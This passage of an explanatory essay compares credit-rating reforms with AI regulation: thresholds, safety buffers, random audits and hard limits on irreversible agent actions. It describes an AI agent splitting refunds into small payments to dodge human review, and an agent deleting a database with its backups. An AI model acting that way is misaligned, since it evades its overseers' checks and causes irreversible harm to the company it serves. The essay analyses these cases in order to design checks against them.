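Two measures are harder to game than one if the rule combines them well. Nvidia could escape the 2022 US chip rule by slowing only a chip's links. If the rule had covered any chip that reached either limit, Nvidia would have had to lower the chip's computing speed too, but the rule would also have caught more harmless chips. Averaging the measures can hide a weak result on one of them, as AWS's trust score can.

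Arnold and Bernardo suggest using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. Developers can measure compute early and can't easily disguise it, while capability tests are closer to the actual danger. Under such a rule, a developer that crossed the compute line would only have to test its model, and any heavier duties would depend on the results. Developers would have little reason to keep their compute just below the line, but more reason to influence the tests.

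*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford University workshop on AI risk, recommends safety buffers sized to the possible measurement error, with larger buffers for more dangerous tiers. With test errors like those in the earlier example, a company would need a score of about 45 or lower to be 95% confident that a model is below a line at 50. For a tier where a mistake could be catastrophic, the company might want 99.9% confidence, which would require a score of about 41 or lower.

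A buffer moves the threshold but doesn't reduce how sharply the consequences change there. It does give developers a reason to improve the evidence, because they can shrink the buffer by building a more accurate test.

### Limits on totals and random checks

A limit on the total, such as the US rule on linked data centers or a cap on an agent's combined refunds, removes the benefit of splitting one large action into several small ones. It fails when nobody can tell which actions belong together.

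Caputo and colleagues describe a broader version called a risk budget. The developer would estimate the chance and severity of each harm, then choose the cheapest safeguards that brought the total down to an acceptable level. Developers would have a reason to invent better safeguards, and a small improvement anywhere would count. But Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce a useful number for harms such as damage to fundamental rights. A developer that estimates its own risks could also stay within the budget by choosing optimistic figures.

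Random checks can replace a sharp line where there are many small decisions. Suppose a company has an employee review every refund of $500 or more and none below. It could instead make the chance of review proportional to the amount, so that a $50 refund has a 10% chance and any refund of $500 or more is always reviewed. An agent that splits $1,920 into four payments of $480 then faces a 96% chance of review on each. If it makes 192 payments of $10, each has a 2% chance of review, and the chance that none is reviewed is also about 2%. The expected number of reviews is 3.84 either way, so splitting brings no advantage on average.

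This system doesn't need a record of earlier payments, so it works even where a new session would reset a running total. But some customers with small, legitimate refunds will wait longer than others purely by chance, and the reviews are useful only if the employees read what they approve.

A regulator could randomly audit companies that classify their own products. In the invented example, a false score of 49 saves €400,000. If the regulator audits one product in ten and always detects a false score, honesty is cheaper only if the company expects to pay more than €4 million when caught, including the cost of the duties it avoided. The regulator can audit more often just below the line, where gaming is most likely. It should still audit some products well below the line, or companies will aim for a lower score.

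### Human review in place of automatic consequences

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to loosen the link between ratings and their consequences. In 2010, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA stands for credit rating agency). It called on authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations wherever they could find a safe alternative, most urgently where ratings triggered automatic responses. Banks and investors were to make their own credit assessments, with ratings as one input. Supervisors could encourage this by limiting the share of a portfolio that relied on ratings alone.

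In the principles, the FSB also opposed contracts in which a downgrade automatically triggers a large collateral call. It preferred adjusting collateral frequently, ideally daily, as market prices change. Under that approach, AIG would still have owed collateral as the securities it guaranteed lost value, but a downgrade would not have added billions of dollars at once to the amount it owed.

In its final review, the FSB (2014) called its members' plans to reduce reliance on credit ratings a significant step but said more work was needed, partly because alternative standards were hard to find. The FSB's summary of the review reports good progress in removing ratings from laws and regulations. Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on ‘uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance* quotes a further warning that countries might replace ratings with "mechanistic reliance on a very limited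 number of alternative measures". US insurance regulators kept ratings but made the steps between capital classes smaller. As Gschossmann and colleagues explain, a rated bond's capital class still follows mechanically from its rating.

A bank that assesses its own assets has a reason to rate them too highly, so the FSB's principles also include a request that supervisors guard against upward bias. Frontier AI developers already rely heavily on their own judgement when they assign risk levels. Giving them more discretion would worsen this conflict of interest, so they need independent evaluators more than they need flexibility in the consequences of each level.

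Human review would be more useful before a regulator withdraws a popular model. The rules could require officials to find out who depends on the model and what they could switch to, then choose between a full suspension and a narrower restriction. If an AI agent is demoted in the middle of a job, a person could decide whether the job should stop. Human review works only if these decisions are rare, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that appeared among many routine ones.

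### How a cliff can return elsewhere

In their September 2026 note for SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, Bennett and colleagues warn that smoothing a cliff can raise the total requirement. When a bank securitises a pool of loans, it divides the pool into layers, and a formula sets the capital it must hold for each layer. An older formula had a steep drop in capital between the riskier layers and the safer ones. Its successors include a setting that makes the drop more gradual, but a higher setting also raises the total capital. If the loans needed €8 million of capital before securitisation, the smoother formula might require €12 million for the same loans afterwards, and the bank might then abandon the deal. Bennett and colleagues would prefer to redesign the formula, for example by scaling down the pool's capital figure before it enters the calculation.

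A cliff removed from one rule can also reappear in another. The EU stopped making a bank's capital relief depend on the current rating of a regulated insurer that guarantees its loans. A proposed amendment would restore that dependence through a cross-reference, and other proposals could recreate it as a condition for a favorable label. Bennett and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to map, across all the related rules, every point where a small change can trigger a jump, and to test what happens when several of these jumps occur in the same downturn.

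They mainly recommend testing an insurer's strength thoroughly when the guarantee begins and not attaching automatic consequences to later changes. If the insurer weakened, the bank would hold more capital against that risk, limit its exposure or look for a replacement.

Insurers would benefit from this design because banks would value their guarantees more. Michael Bennett works for Arch Insurance (EU) and Georges Duponcheele for a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re. Tamar Joulia-Paris advises an association of credit portfolio managers, Véronique Ormezzano directs a consultancy, and William Perraudin runs a firm that advises financial institutions. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the recommendation to test only at the start. Other evidence supports the two warnings, since the shift to private ratings shows how gaming can move after a reform.

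Testing only at the start would work badly for AI. A bond's terms are mostly fixed, but developers keep improving a model after release, and users find new ways to get more out of it. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying systems repeatedly, from before training to after release. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems launched before its rules take effect has a similar weakness.

In AI too, a cliff could move from the law into purchasing contracts. If the EU made developers' duties rise gradually with compute, but hospitals and government agencies refused to buy any model labelled a systemic risk, developers would still have a strong reason to stay below the threshold for that label.

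### When weak rules backfire

Softer consequences can also reduce safety if they apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

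The effect appears in a small example based on their simplest equations. Suppose each unit of safety brings in €2 million, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of euros, is the square of the number of units it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | €0.75 million | €0.75 million |
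| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | €0.90 million | €0.09 million |
| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | €0.84 million | €0.84 million |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. Requiring the specialist to reach at least 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though that minimum is below the level the product had already reached. The developer knows the specialist must meet the minimum, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety rises and both earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other.

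The model assumes that safer products earn more and that companies always obey the rule. If customers don't pay for safety, the developer may already spend nothing on it, in which case a weak rule can't make it spend less. The result is therefore a reason to check who bears each duty, but not a general argument against light rules. If the EU softened its high-risk category for companies that adapt models, it would matter whether the original developers still had firm duties.

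### When a hard line is right

Replacing a ban with a gradual charge lets companies pay to do what was prohibited. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. If a company could instead pay a fee that rose with the number of victims, the most profitable schemes would continue. When lawmakers want to eliminate a practice, a hard line suits that aim better than a scale, and the cliff in the penalty helps deter violations.

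Irreversible actions also justify a hard line. A company can usually recover a mistaken refund, but not a database that an agent has deleted along with its backups. A high trust score doesn't remove this risk, because an agent that handles such actions correctly 99.9% of the time still has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand attempts. The company should block these actions or require a person's approval at every permission level, and enforce the limit outside the agent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't recall the copies either. A strict capability threshold with a wide safety buffer therefore makes sense before release, even if some harmless models fail it.

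A hard line causes the least trouble where few cases lie close to it. Many refunds fall near $500, but fewer actions are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Sending an email is one of the hard ones, because the agent can send a correction but can't make the recipient forget the original. A company can avoid most of these arguments by listing the forbidden actions, such as deleting backups or transferring ownership of an account, instead of asking the agent to decide what counts as irreversible.
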